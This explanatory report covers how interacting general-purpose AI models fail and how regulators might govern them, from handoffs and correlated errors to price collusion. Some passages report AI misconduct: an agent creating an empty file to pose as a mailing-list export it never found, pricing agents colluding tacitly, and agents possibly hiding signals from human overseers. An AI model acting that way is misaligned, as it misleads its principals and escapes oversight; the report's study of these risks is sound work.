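# Regulating Interactions Between General-Purpose AI Models

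## How general-purpose models come to interact

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many tasks and that companies can build into many products. Large language models, which take in and produce text, are the best-known kind. Some products now contain several models from different companies, and products that weren't built to work together also interact in markets, on websites and through shared files. Two or more general-purpose models, or agents built on them, form a combined system when their outputs affect one another. Each model, agent or tool in the system is a component.

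A manufacturer might use a purchasing assistant to buy spare parts. When an employee asks for 400 pump seals by mid-May, the request goes to an orchestrator, the component that divides a task among other components and collects their results. The orchestrator runs on a model from one developer (the company that trains a model). A document reader, which runs on a second developer's model, extracts prices and terms from catalogues and old contracts. The orchestrator then exchanges offers with the supplier's sales agent, which runs on a third developer's model. A software company, the integrator, combined the orchestrator and the reader and sells them as one product. The manufacturer is both the deployer, because it puts the product to use, and the principal, the party on whose behalf the assistant acts. The sales agent's principal is the supplier. The combined system therefore has three models,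 only two of which are in the integrator's product.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute study prepared for the Australian government, reports that AI agents from the company Pactum already negotiate with suppliers for Walmart within set limits. Humans still negotiate for the suppliers, and the study treats the use of agents on both sides as a near-term extension.

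An agent is a model with software that lets it plan, act through tools, observe the result and repeat. The orchestrator and the supplier's agent both work this way. The document reader probably does not, because it takes a file, returns a list of fields and stops. It still matters as a component, because a price it misreads can reach the supplier as an offer. Two running copies of one model, each with its own instructions and history, can affect each other as much as two different models can. Several parties may control even a single agent. Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* gives the example of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, where different parties may govern the model, the application around it and the settings under which it runs.

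### Designed interaction

A designed interaction is one that someone intended and built. The simplest form is a pipeline, in which each component's output becomes the next one's input, as when the reader passes its list to the orchestrator. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026. They found that customer-facing systems of this kind often have only one agent active at a time and hand over the whole original request, which leaves little room for misunderstanding.

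An orchestrator assigns parts of a task to sub-agents that work in parallel, as coding tools already do. Because the orchestrator also writes the instructions, a mistake in its plan can reach every sub-agent.

One model can also check another. The integrator might add a model that compares each order with the employee's request before the order goes out. This check helps only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes, and models with a common training history tend to miss the same errors.

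Protocols, which are shared rules for messages between programs, connect components that no single integrator assembled. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) links an agent to tools and data sources, and Agent2Agent (A2A) links agents to each other. Under A2A, an agent publishes an "agent card", a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack*, 2026). Another agent reads the card and delegates a task without a person arranging the handover. Since March 2026 the standard has included signed cards, so the purchasing assistant can verify the identity behind a card, but a signature is not evidence of how the agent will behave. In an example from the Agentic AI Foundation, a planning agent delegates a route to a vendor's agent it has not interacted with before, and A2A does not specify how the vendor's agent produces its answer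 internally.

It is hard to judge how common these interactions are. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project counts close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. The Agentic AI Foundation names more than 150 organisations behind A2A and reports production use in supply chains, finance and Huawei's phone assistant. But both bodies are promoting their own standard, and a download doesn't mean that two companies' agents are working together. Reid and colleagues found that organisations rarely build systems of explicitly connected agents, except for coding. The connectors have probably spread faster than their use between firms.

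### Accidental interaction

An accidental interaction is one that nobody planned. A company with one agent can easily deploy many, and agents with separate tasks in the same environment will encounter each other, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' summary of the Gradient study.

Suppose the supplier has no sales agent, only a customer-service chatbot that it tested with human buyers. The purchasing assistant writes to the chatbot anyway. The supplier still believes it runs a self-contained system used by people, but its chatbot and the purchasing assistant now form a combined system. Reid and colleagues report that consumer agents, such as those built on OpenClaw, an open-source framework from January 2026, already appear as "users" of companies' service channels. The supplier could open a separate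 channel for agents, but it cannot make every agent's owner use it. Capable agents also increasingly get past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to screen out programs.

Agents can affect each other without exchanging messages. Two employees' assistants may edit the same calendar. If a purchasing assistant enters an estimated price in the parts database, another department's agent may read it a week later as a firm quotation. Agents can also affect each other less directly, through markets. Retailers' pricing systems change prices many times a day in response to competitors' live prices. The assistants of a hundred manufacturers could respond to one shortage notice by ordering on the same morning, without any information about each other.

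### What "predictable" can mean

Regulators cannot reasonably expect a model to behave identically every time it runs the same task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) turned off the deliberate randomness in models' answers wherever the developer allowed it, but results still varied between runs because of factors such as server load and rounding. Regulators can ask for weaker but more useful assurances: known failure rates under stated conditions, limited consequences, and behaviour that stays within what has been tested.

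The US aviation regulator's target failure rate is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Evidence on how often AI agents fail is much more limited. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. Accuracy rose markedly over that period, but reliability rose only slightly.

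A regulator also needs to know whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time, which an average failure rate doesn't show. The same researchers therefore measure outcome consistency. They run each task several times, take the share $p$ of runs in which the agent succeeds, give the task a score of $(2p - 1)^2$ and average the scores over all tasks. A task that the agent always completes, or always fails, scores 1, and a task that it completes half the time scores 0. Two document readers that are each right 90% of the time can therefore score differently. One that fails on every handwritten invoice and on nothing else scores 1, while one that misreads any document one time in ten, at random, scores 0.64. The manufacturer using the first reader can send handwritten invoices to a clerk, but with the second it would have to check every document to catch the errors.

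(The researchers themselves use "predictability" more narrowly, for whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates its good answers from its bad ones. Recent models have improved at the matching. On the general assistant tasks, some of the newest got worse at the separating.)

For consequences, both Rabanser and colleagues and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) use the classical formula

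$$R \approx P(\text{violation}) \times \mathbb{E}[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}]$$

that is, the chance of a breach times its average severity when it happens. Two purchasing assistants can have the same $R$ and deserve different treatment. One overpays by €50 on one order in a hundred; the other places a mistaken order for €50,000 once in a hundred thousand. Each loses 50 cents per order on average. Most agent failures are benign and a few are catastrophic, which is why Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score and treat it as a hard constraint. A spending limit bounds the loss even where nobody knows the failure rate, so it is often the easiest kind of predictability for a rule to demand. It has to cover a period as well as a single order, or ten thousand small orders will slip under it.

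Any measured rate holds only for the conditions of the test. Rabanser and colleagues tested single agents under ordinary faults rather than attack, so their figures do not directly measure combined systems. For a combined system, the stated conditions have to include the other components, their versions and the kind of counterparty. Reid and colleagues describe a booking agent that passes its evaluation in a marketplace with a handful of other booking agents. Six months later it competes with dozens, which puts it outside the tested conditions even though the agent itself has not changed.

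### Why safe components do not guarantee a safe whole

Suppose tests show that the document reader is right in 98% of cases and the orchestrator in 97%. If their errors are independent, the pair should be right in about 95% of cases. But this figure also assumes that the orchestrator does as well on the reader's output as on the inputs its testers supplied. The reader might return "deadline: 14 May", meaning the day the goods leave the warehouse, while the orchestrator treats it as the day they arrive. The seals would then come late every time, even though each component meets its own specification. A fixed message format does not prevent this, since two organisations can fill the same field with different meanings.

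*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that deliberately produced this kind of failure. The researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on the Indian rule of pulling over to the left, then put the two in the same simulated traffic. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 scenes (77.5%), compared with 2 of 40 (5%) for copies without the special training. The experiment shows that two models can each follow a sound rule and still fail together in most cases. The result can't be used to estimate how often this happens in practice, because the models are old, the sample is small and the researchers chose the rules to clash.

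Better components would not remove the difficulty when principals want different things. Even if the assistant faithfully serves the manufacturer and the sales agent faithfully serves the supplier, the negotiation can still end badly for both companies. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) classes collusion, cascading failures and information leakage among agents as dynamics that no single-agent safety evaluation can predict. That may be too strong for simple pipelines, where components interact little. Combining components can also improve safety, since a good checker makes the whole system safer than its parts. Certifying each component therefore does not establish whether the whole system is safe.

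### Three governance tiers

If a failure can arise between two components, it matters who has authority over both. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into tiers by the minimum governance common to any two interacting agents.

| Tier | What binds the agents | In the purchasing example | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs every agent | Orchestrator and document reader | The deployer, which can specify, inspect, monitor and stop every agent |
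| Federated governance | Several organisations accept a shared framework | Negotiation with the supplier's agent under a standing agreement or on a marketplace | Each organisation, for its own agents; the participants jointly or the marketplace operator, for what passes between them |
| Open environment | No shared authority | Negotiation with an unknown seller's agent | Each organisation, for its own agents only; anything more takes collective action |

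The tier does not depend on the number of developers. The orchestrator and the reader come from different developers but still fall under singular governance, because Reid and colleagues treat an AI vendor and its customer as joint deployers of one agent. This approach is simple but overstates the deployer's control. The manufacturer can restrict or replace the reader, but it cannot see how the developer trained the model and may have no say over when the developer updates it.

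The tier also does not depend on whether an interaction is designed or accidental. Two assistants can accidentally interfere with each other in one company's calendar, while A2A is designed to let unfamiliar agents interact. Reid and colleagues hold that an organisation enters a higher tier by choosing to operate there. This is hard to reconcile with their own warning about unannounced agents, since the supplier with the chatbot made no such choice, yet its system left singular governance when the first customer's agent contacted it.

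Under federated governance, the framework can fix the meaning of terms such as "deadline", require joint tests and monitor traffic across all participants, which no single participant can do. In an open environment, a deployer can either restrict its agent to a few tools and narrow goals or deal only with agents that meet the same voluntary standards, an approach that Reid and colleagues call polycentric governance. Much of what the second approach needs is missing. No widely trusted body issues identities to agents, and no operator can halt a failure that spreads across several platforms. The law still applies in open environments, though a regulator may have power over the manufacturer or the seller but not both.

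### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The tiers group interactions by who can intervene, while Hammond and colleagues group failures by the agents' objectives and whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure between agents that have the same objective, such as the reader and the orchestrator, which used "deadline" in two different senses. Conflict is failure between agents whose objectives differ but overlap. This broad definition includes any outcome that could have been better for one party without being worse for another. If the assistant and the supplier's agent both hold out for a better price until the delivery date has passed, that is conflict, even though neither behaved aggressively. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, typically at a third party's expense. The agents of three rival suppliers might settle into matching each other's price rises without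 being instructed to or exchanging messages. A checking model that let the orchestrator's breaches pass would also be colluding.

Applying these labels requires knowing the agents' objectives, which an outsider often doesn't. A wrong delivery date from the supplier's agent may be an honest mismatch or a bargaining move. The labels also don't cover every failure. An error or a malicious instruction can pass from agent to agent without involving anyone's objectives. Hammond and colleagues deal with such cases under seven "risk factors", which are conditions that make failure more likely, such as unequal information, network effects and weak security. Reid and colleagues give propagation its own category.

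The division matters to regulators mainly because better models may not reduce all three problems. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as models get better at communicating and at anticipating one another. They don't expect the same for conflict and collusion, where the agents' objectives are themselves at odds with the outcome people want and more capable agents may make things worse.

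## How systems built from several models fail

Designed interactions fail mostly through miscoordination or the spread of an error, and an investigator can trace these failures from one component to the next. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) traced failures in 1,642 recorded runs of seven frameworks for building multi-agent software. They sorted the failures into 14 types under three headings: flaws in system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking. Misalignment between agents accounted for about 32% of failures.

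The 32% share depends on what counts as a failure between agents. Cases where an agent acted against its own stated reasoning account for 13.2 of the 32 percentage points, and an agent working alone can fail this way too. Without those cases, the share falls to about 19%. The test runs also used older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) looked instead at failures from software projects on GitHub and found that 63% of them belonged to types with no counterpart among the 14 types used for the test runs. Regulators shouldn't expect one in three failures in products to be between agents, because that figure comes from a single set of test runs.

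### Misread handoffs

A handoff is the point at which one component passes work to another. Suppose an employee asks the purchasing assistant for 400 pump seals, "the same as last time". The orchestrator requests the price of the usual seal from the document reader. The document reader finds two old contracts, one for 40 mm seals and one for 45 mm, and returns the price from the more recent one. It leaves out the size because the orchestrator requested only the price. The orchestrator treats this as the price for the size the plant uses and makes an offer. Both components made reasonable guesses, but neither received any sign that the other had guessed.

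The usual fix is a structured handoff, a form with required fields that ordinary software checks before the message is passed on. If the "size" field is empty, the assistant has to stop and ask for it. Reid and colleagues rank this among the most effective technical measures and quote GitHub's engineers, who blame such failures on "missing structure, not model capability".

Standard message formats alone probably won't prevent misunderstandings between models. Cemri and colleagues found that they were often not enough, because an agent also has to work out what the other agent doesn't know. Checking that every field is filled catches a missing value but not a wrong one, and a language model can easily fill an empty field with a plausible guess. The format's designer must also have known in advance which details would matter, so as to include fields for them.

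Newer models still guess. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a test of single agents, found that when a model failed a task in all three attempts, the most common cause, at 21.9%, was that it acted on an assumption without reading the data it had. *OrchestraBench* (2026) inserted faults into the prompts of a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent that was working through a chain of arithmetic steps. When the fault was an ambiguous delegation, the agent reached the right result in 9 of 30 runs, compared with 12 of 30 when the researchers presented the task as a loan approval. The difference is small, but the business setting may have made the intended operation easier to infer.

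### Errors that pass from stage to stage

A mistake becomes more serious when the next component accepts it as a fact. Suppose the purchasing assistant works in six stages: it reads the request, finds the contract, extracts the price, compares suppliers, writes the offer and places the order. If each stage is right 98% of the time and errors are independent, the final result is right in

$$0.98^6 \approx 0.886$$

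or about 89% of cases. Of 1,000 orders, about 114 go wrong, compared with 20 for a single stage.

Whether the six stages fail independently matters less than whether 98% is a realistic success rate for each. If the stages never failed on the same order, the result would be right 88% of the time, and if they always failed on the same orders, 98%. Overlapping errors therefore help a pipeline, although they keep one model from catching another's errors when it is used as a check. In *Claw-Eval*, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 91.3% of general tasks at least once in three attempts but only 75.2% all three times. A stage is usually simpler than these whole tasks, but 98% is still not a pessimistic figure for a difficult stage.

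The calculation also assumes that later stages don't correct earlier errors. They do correct some, but apparently not many. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a pipeline with a planner, an executor and a critic, in which a flawed initial plan was the best predictor of failure and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. *OrchestraBench* suggests that recovery depends on the type of error. On the arithmetic chain, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5 always recovered from a failed tool call, but never when misleading material had entered their context or when they had acted too early. A false figure looks like any other, so it is usually harder to notice than a failed tool call.

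Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured how far an error travels. They ran each task twice, once normally and once with an inserted error, and had another model score how much each agent's input and output differed between the runs. From this they estimated how strongly each agent passes a difference on. In a chain with only one kind of error, their method reduces to

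$$d_{\text{end}} \approx m_1 \times m_2 \times \cdots \times m_n \times d_{\text{start}}$$

where $d$ is the size of the difference and $m_i$ is the share that agent $i$ passes on. If three agents each pass on 80%, about half of the original difference reaches the end. Where two routes lead to the final agent, their contributions add up. The full method tracks four kinds of error at once, since a false fact at one stage can turn into an invented source at the next. Across six workflows built on three Qwen models, the predicted vulnerability of a system had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured one. A simpler statistical prediction that ignored the individual agents managed 0.47.

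The main design fix is to check the final output against the original task, as well as checking each stage against its own instructions. When Cemri and colleagues added such a check, success rose by 15.6%. But a vague request limits what the check can catch. If a user asks for "the same as last time", a checker that cannot open the old order has no way to tell that an order for 400 seals specifies the wrong size. The check also comes late in the process, and it must happen before the assistant sends anything it cannot take back.

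A checker also needs to know what evidence the answer is based on. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting pipeline that produced a confident probability without any later stage verifying that earlier ones had found substantial evidence. Supplying evidence along the way can help. Yu and colleagues used their estimates to choose an agent and gave it retrieved documents, which raised final accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points while increasing the text processed by 16%. The baseline had no added documents, so giving them to any agent would probably have produced some of the gain.

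### False agreement

Integrators often have two models answer the same question and treat agreement as a sign that the answer is right, so they miss any error that both models make.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. The 60% figure applies only to the smaller leaderboard, though Reid and colleagues attribute it to the whole set of models.

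Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. If their errors are independent, the second model is wrong on about a tenth of the questions the first gets wrong, so both are wrong on about 10. If they give the same wrong answer to 60% of those questions, about 6 errors pass without disagreement. If both models are wrong on 50 of the same questions instead of 10, about 30 errors pass at the same 60% rate.

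| Out of 1,000 questions | Independent errors | Both err on the same 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Both models wrong | 10 | 50 |
| Same wrong answer, so undetected | 6 | 30 |
| Models disagree | 184 | 120 |

The last row would mislead anyone who judges such a system by how often its models agree. The pair with five times as many undetected errors disagrees less often, so it looks more reliable.

Using varied models reduces shared errors somewhat. Kim and colleagues found that models made more similar errors when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. But more accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Different brand names don't guarantee different models. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between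 the two.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why variety can disappoint. For two models with error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and a correlation $\rho$ between their errors, the rate at which both are wrong is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho \sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

In the example, both error rates are 10%, so the probability that both models err is $0.01 + 0.09\rho$. The second column of the table corresponds to a correlation $\rho$ of about 0.44. Replacing one model with a less similar one lowers $\rho$, but the gain can disappear if the new model is less accurate.

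In one experiment, 15 models from five families judged true and false claims, and a simple classifier read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Across individual pairs, the share ranged from 0.5% to 29%. A rule requiring models from different developers would be easy to write and verify, but a regulator would learn much more from the shared error rate of the actual pair.

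Adding more models to a vote also has limited benefits. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Every model was wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). Voting can only select an answer that at least one model proposed, so it could not have exceeded 94.8% accuracy. An estimate based on correlations between pairs of models had predicted that all of them would fail together on only about 2% of problems, so testing components two at a time can understate the risk for a larger panel. The models may have given different wrong answers, so disagreement might still have exposed some of the 17 failures. Chen also found that among systems of similar quality, a varied group did better than repeated answers from one model.

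Models may also agree only because they influenced each other. Developers train language models to be agreeable to users, and the same tendency can make an agent give up a correct answer when other agents disagree. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* reports a forecasting case in which criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view. Reid and colleagues recommend blind voting, in which each agent answers before it sees the others' answers. This prevents conformity but does not correct errors the models already share.

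Some shared errors are detectable even when nobody knows the right answer. For example, the integrator can ask both models whether a contract price includes delivery, and separately whether it excludes delivery. If both models answer yes to both questions, they must share an error. Gorbett and colleagues tested this method on pairs of opposite claims. After they corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, it exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' text answers, depending on how they measured. It cannot expose the rest, where both models consistently give the same wrong answer.

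### Shared records that drift from the truth

An agent can put a false entry in a shared file. The next agent may read it as fact and build on it, and later agents then find what looks like independent support for the error. The meaning of an instruction can drift in the same way if agents keep adapting to each other's reading of it.

A well-documented case comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies have their own computers, a group chat and lasting memory. In spring 2025 the agents set out to write a story and celebrate it in person with 100 people. According to AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event*, OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file named as if it were an export of the list, instead of reporting that the list was missing.

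Reid and colleagues say that every agent that found the file then treated its existence as proof. Four agents (o3, Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) spent four days searching for the list, although several people told them it had never existed. Opus eventually tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and produced a list of the agents themselves and the helpdesk. In a message reproduced in AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, an organiser told the agents that one of them had probably hallucinated the data and that all of them had then recorded it in memory.

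The failure happened even though the agents came from three developers. Using different models helps when they form their judgements separately, but these agents were reading the same record, so even a very different model would have started from the same falsehood. This is one case with 2025 models, and nobody ran a comparison group from a single developer, so mixing developers may still have made the failure less likely.

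Labeling each record with who created it, when, and on what evidence would fix this. A label such as "created by Sonnet at o3's request, no source" would have distinguished the empty file from a real export. The label "estimate" would show that the price in the manufacturer's parts database was a guess.

Labels have weaknesses. An agent that summarises a record into its own memory may drop the label, and a genuine source can still be wrong. Labels also work only if agents take them into account, and agents in the AI Village disregarded people who told them the truth directly. Reid and colleagues therefore also recommend periodically checking important facts against an outside source. They point out that existing tests measure how easily an agent adopts a false belief, but not how hard that belief is to correct. Until better evidence exists, an integrator should probably plan to correct every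 copy of a false claim, including those in the agents' private memories.

### When every component passes its own check

Some harms show up only in totals. A lender can check that each component treats like cases alike and still approve far fewer people from one group. de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, simulated this at the bank Santander's AI laboratory. Their 200 components assessed applicants from two groups that were equally creditworthy, but one group had short credit histories, which made its scores less certain. Each component worked out a cautious score:

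$$\text{score} = \text{estimated creditworthiness} - \text{caution} \times \text{uncertainty}$$

In the simulation, an applicant's score is the estimate minus caution times uncertainty. With a caution of 0.3, two applicants with the same estimate of 0.5 but uncertainties of 0.30 and 0.65 score 0.41 and 0.305. If the pass mark were 0.35, only the applicant with the longer history would get the loan. Every component always passed the local check, which tested only whether applicants with equal scores received equal decisions. But the components became more cautious over time in response to a shared signal about losses, and the gap in approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points. With a monitor that tracked approvals across the whole population and reduced the authority of the worst components, the gap stayed at 5.2 points.

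The simulation's components were formulas rather than language models, and the researchers built in both the unequal uncertainty and the growing caution. The local check was also weak, since comparing the two groups' approval rates at a single component would probably have revealed the gap. The simulation is therefore better evidence that a check of procedure can miss an unfair outcome than that combining the components created the unfairness.

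A group of models can be more biased than any of its members. For *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (2025), Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues, most of them at the payments company Visa, had 20 groups of three different language models discuss credit and income cases until they agreed. They then compared results for men and women. In one group, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Nemo individually had accuracy gaps of 10.8 to 11.5 percentage points between the sexes, but the group's gap was 13.3 or 13.6 points, depending on the form of the discussion. Another group had a smaller gap than any of its members. On most measures, working in a group typically reduced bias slightly, but in a few cases it increased bias sharply, by up to tenfold.

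Some of these differences may be chance, since the income test covered only 488 people and a handful of answers can produce a two-point change. Even so, Madigan and colleagues could not predict the bias of a group of models from the bias of its members, so a lender has to measure the outcome of the whole system. This is harder in practice than in the Santander simulation, where the monitor had immediate access to the exact gap. A real lender may learn of a gap late and may have incomplete information about who belongs to which demographic group. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues leave both problems, and the question of what intervening would cost the business, to field trials.

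## How separately deployed models disturb one another

Agents from separate companies can push up prices together, use up a shared resource, overreact to the same news or pass on false information, even though nobody connected them. A lender can add up the decisions of all its own components, but a company whose agent trades in a market sees only that agent's results, so the total may go unmeasured.

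There is little evidence about current models in real markets. Delta Air Lines has announced that it uses generative AI to set some domestic fares, but Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that such deployments are too recent to have produced public data at scale. Researchers have therefore relied on simulations, data about older pricing software, and Moltbook, a social network for agents.

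### Prices that rise without an agreement

Two sellers can keep prices high without agreeing to, if each expects the other to match any price cut. Economists call this tacit collusion. Suppose two suppliers sell the same pump seal for €15, and competition would bring the price down to €12. A supplier that cuts its price to €14 wins customers until its rival responds. If the rival matches the cut within the hour, the first supplier has given up €1 a seal for very few extra sales. Pricing software can make tacit collusion easier to sustain because it detects and responds to price cuts sooner (Clark and Ershov, 2023, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*).

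*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether language models reach such prices unprompted. Two simulated firms each had a GPT-4 agent set its prices. In each of 300 rounds, the agents saw both firms' past prices and their own sales and profit, then set a new price. They could not exchange messages. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion or that the competitor was a computer.

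The benchmark was the price at which neither firm could earn more in a single round by changing its own price alone. With a production cost of 1, this competitive price was 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both firms would have charged 1.92. The agents priced above the competitive level under both prompts tested, either of which a merchant could easily write in good faith. One prompt included an instruction not to undermine profitability, and agents given it earned profits close to a monopolist's. The other included a statement that lower prices usually sell more, and agents given it charged 1.69 on average.

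The agents' written plans suggest that they kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. Fish and colleagues reset the simulation to earlier rounds and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, which raised its next price by 0.039 on average. Retaliation was mild, however. Under the prompt with the higher prices, a 10-cent cut by the rival was associated with a cut of about 1 cent in the next round. The agents may have been more inclined to avoid starting a price war than to retaliate in one.

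The tendency persists in models newer than GPT-4. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt, and the average price was 1.79, or 22% above the competitive level. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) reports a weaker effect with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the same prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% exceeded the monopoly price. With the second prompt, the average price fell below the competitive level. Regulators therefore can't assume that a newer model will price competitively, or that every model will collude.

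Most of these experiments pair identical agents, though real competitors differ. Keppo and colleagues varied one feature of the sellers at a time, using agents based on the open-source model DeepSeek-R1. They called an agent "patient" if it was prompted to maximise profit over a long period.

| Sellers in the simulated market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
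| One patient agent and one that seeks immediate profit | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to data on rivals' past prices | 7% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| One patient agent and one older type of learning algorithm | 2% to 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in goals and data weakened collusion between the models much more than a difference in model size did. When the models differed in size, the larger one set a high price and the smaller one followed. A rule that only required competitors to use different models might therefore do little to reduce collusion, while limits on sharing price data could do more.

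Having more sellers doesn't reliably keep prices competitive either. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five simulated firms running on GPT-4 chose how much to produce and invest, instead of setting prices directly. Prices still averaged between 12% and 32% above the competitive level. The two experiments used different models and market designs, so they don't show which difference kept prices high.

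How a company deploys a model can also decide the outcome. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) simulated a market where two firms sell identical goods and the cheaper one wins every sale. Most standard pricing algorithms end up pricing near cost under these conditions. When both firms used language-model agents that read a raw record of both firms' recent prices and set a price every round, prices stayed high. Prices moved towards the competitive level when both firms used agents that read a summary of past results and, only every 25 rounds, updated the probability of choosing each possible price. In some markets with one agent of each kind, one agent kept its price high and the other sold just below it, so both prices stayed above cost.

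A regulator who inspects only the model and the prompt would miss this difference. The regulator also needs to know how often the agent sets prices, what information it receives about its rivals and what it keeps in memory. The integrator or the deployer usually decides these things, and the model's developer may know nothing about them.

Telling agents not to collude helps, but it may not be enough. When Garra added a warning to the prompts, prices fell but still exceeded the competitive level. Deducting expected damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to that level, and adding a third seller that priced at random lowered them further. Both remedies are harder to apply outside a simulation, because an authority would have to estimate the competitive price before it could calculate an overcharge, and it cannot simply order a new competitor into the market.

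These experiments probably understate the risk in one respect, because the agents could communicate only through prices. Fish and colleagues cite a test by Andon Labs in which agents had other ways to communicate and used them to collude. Agents may also be able to hide signals to each other in text that looks innocent to a human overseer, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's summary of work by Hammond and colleagues.

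### Field evidence from German petrol stations

The best field evidence on pricing software comes from German petrol stations, though their algorithms were not language models. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) covers every station's prices from 2016 to 2018, before and after pricing software that learns from data became widely available there in 2017.

The stations did not disclose whether they used it, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of three measures shifted within four weeks: how often it changed prices, by how much, and how fast it responded to rivals. About 30% of stations met this test. Better-run stations might be more likely both to adopt and to earn more. To separate the effect of adoption from that of good management, the researchers used the share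 of a brand's stations that had adopted to predict whether each station would.

In areas with two stations, margins rose by 3.2 cents per litre, or roughly 38%, when both adopted the software. Margins didn't change when only one adopted it, and stations without a local competitor saw no significant change. If the software had raised margins only by predicting demand better, it should have helped those stations too, so the pattern suggests weaker competition.

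(Some summaries give 28% instead of 38%. That figure comes from an earlier working paper by Assad and colleagues. Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, put the increase at almost 40% in the final version, which covers markets with two or three stations.)

The timing and the price responses fit tacit collusion. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which would have given it time to learn. Stations in these markets became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. A station could therefore expect to gain little by cutting its price.

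The study cannot show whether two separate programs learned this independently. Harrington (2024) reports that software from a2i Systems was widely adopted in Germany. If both stations in an area bought from the same vendor, the increase may have come partly from the shared software. Clark and Ershov recommend a census of pricing software because nobody outside the industry knows which station uses which product.

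Petrol is also an unusually favourable market for tacit collusion. The product is nearly identical everywhere, and German law makes stations report price changes in real time, so rivals can see each other's prices. The study shows that pricing software can weaken competition outside a laboratory, but its 38% figure isn't an estimate for language models in other markets.

The year's delay may not apply to language models either. The agents in the GPT-4 experiment reached high prices within 300 rounds, without earlier training in that market. At six price changes a day, 300 rounds would take 50 days.

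### Exhausting a shared resource

Agents can also harm one another by each taking a little too much of a shared resource. Suppose five agents draw on one stock, and every unit they leave grows into two by the next month. An agent that leaves 10 units adds 20 to next month's stock, but if the five then share equally, it gets back only 4. It does better by taking the 10 now, and if all five do so, the stock runs out.

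*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) tested whether agents can sustain a shared resource, using a simulation called GovSim. Five agents running on the same model share a fishery, a pasture or an environment that their activity pollutes. Every month they privately decide how much to take, and they can negotiate with each other. If the stock falls below 5 units, it collapses and nobody can take any more. All but the strongest models failed to sustain the resource, and even the best had a survival rate below 54%.

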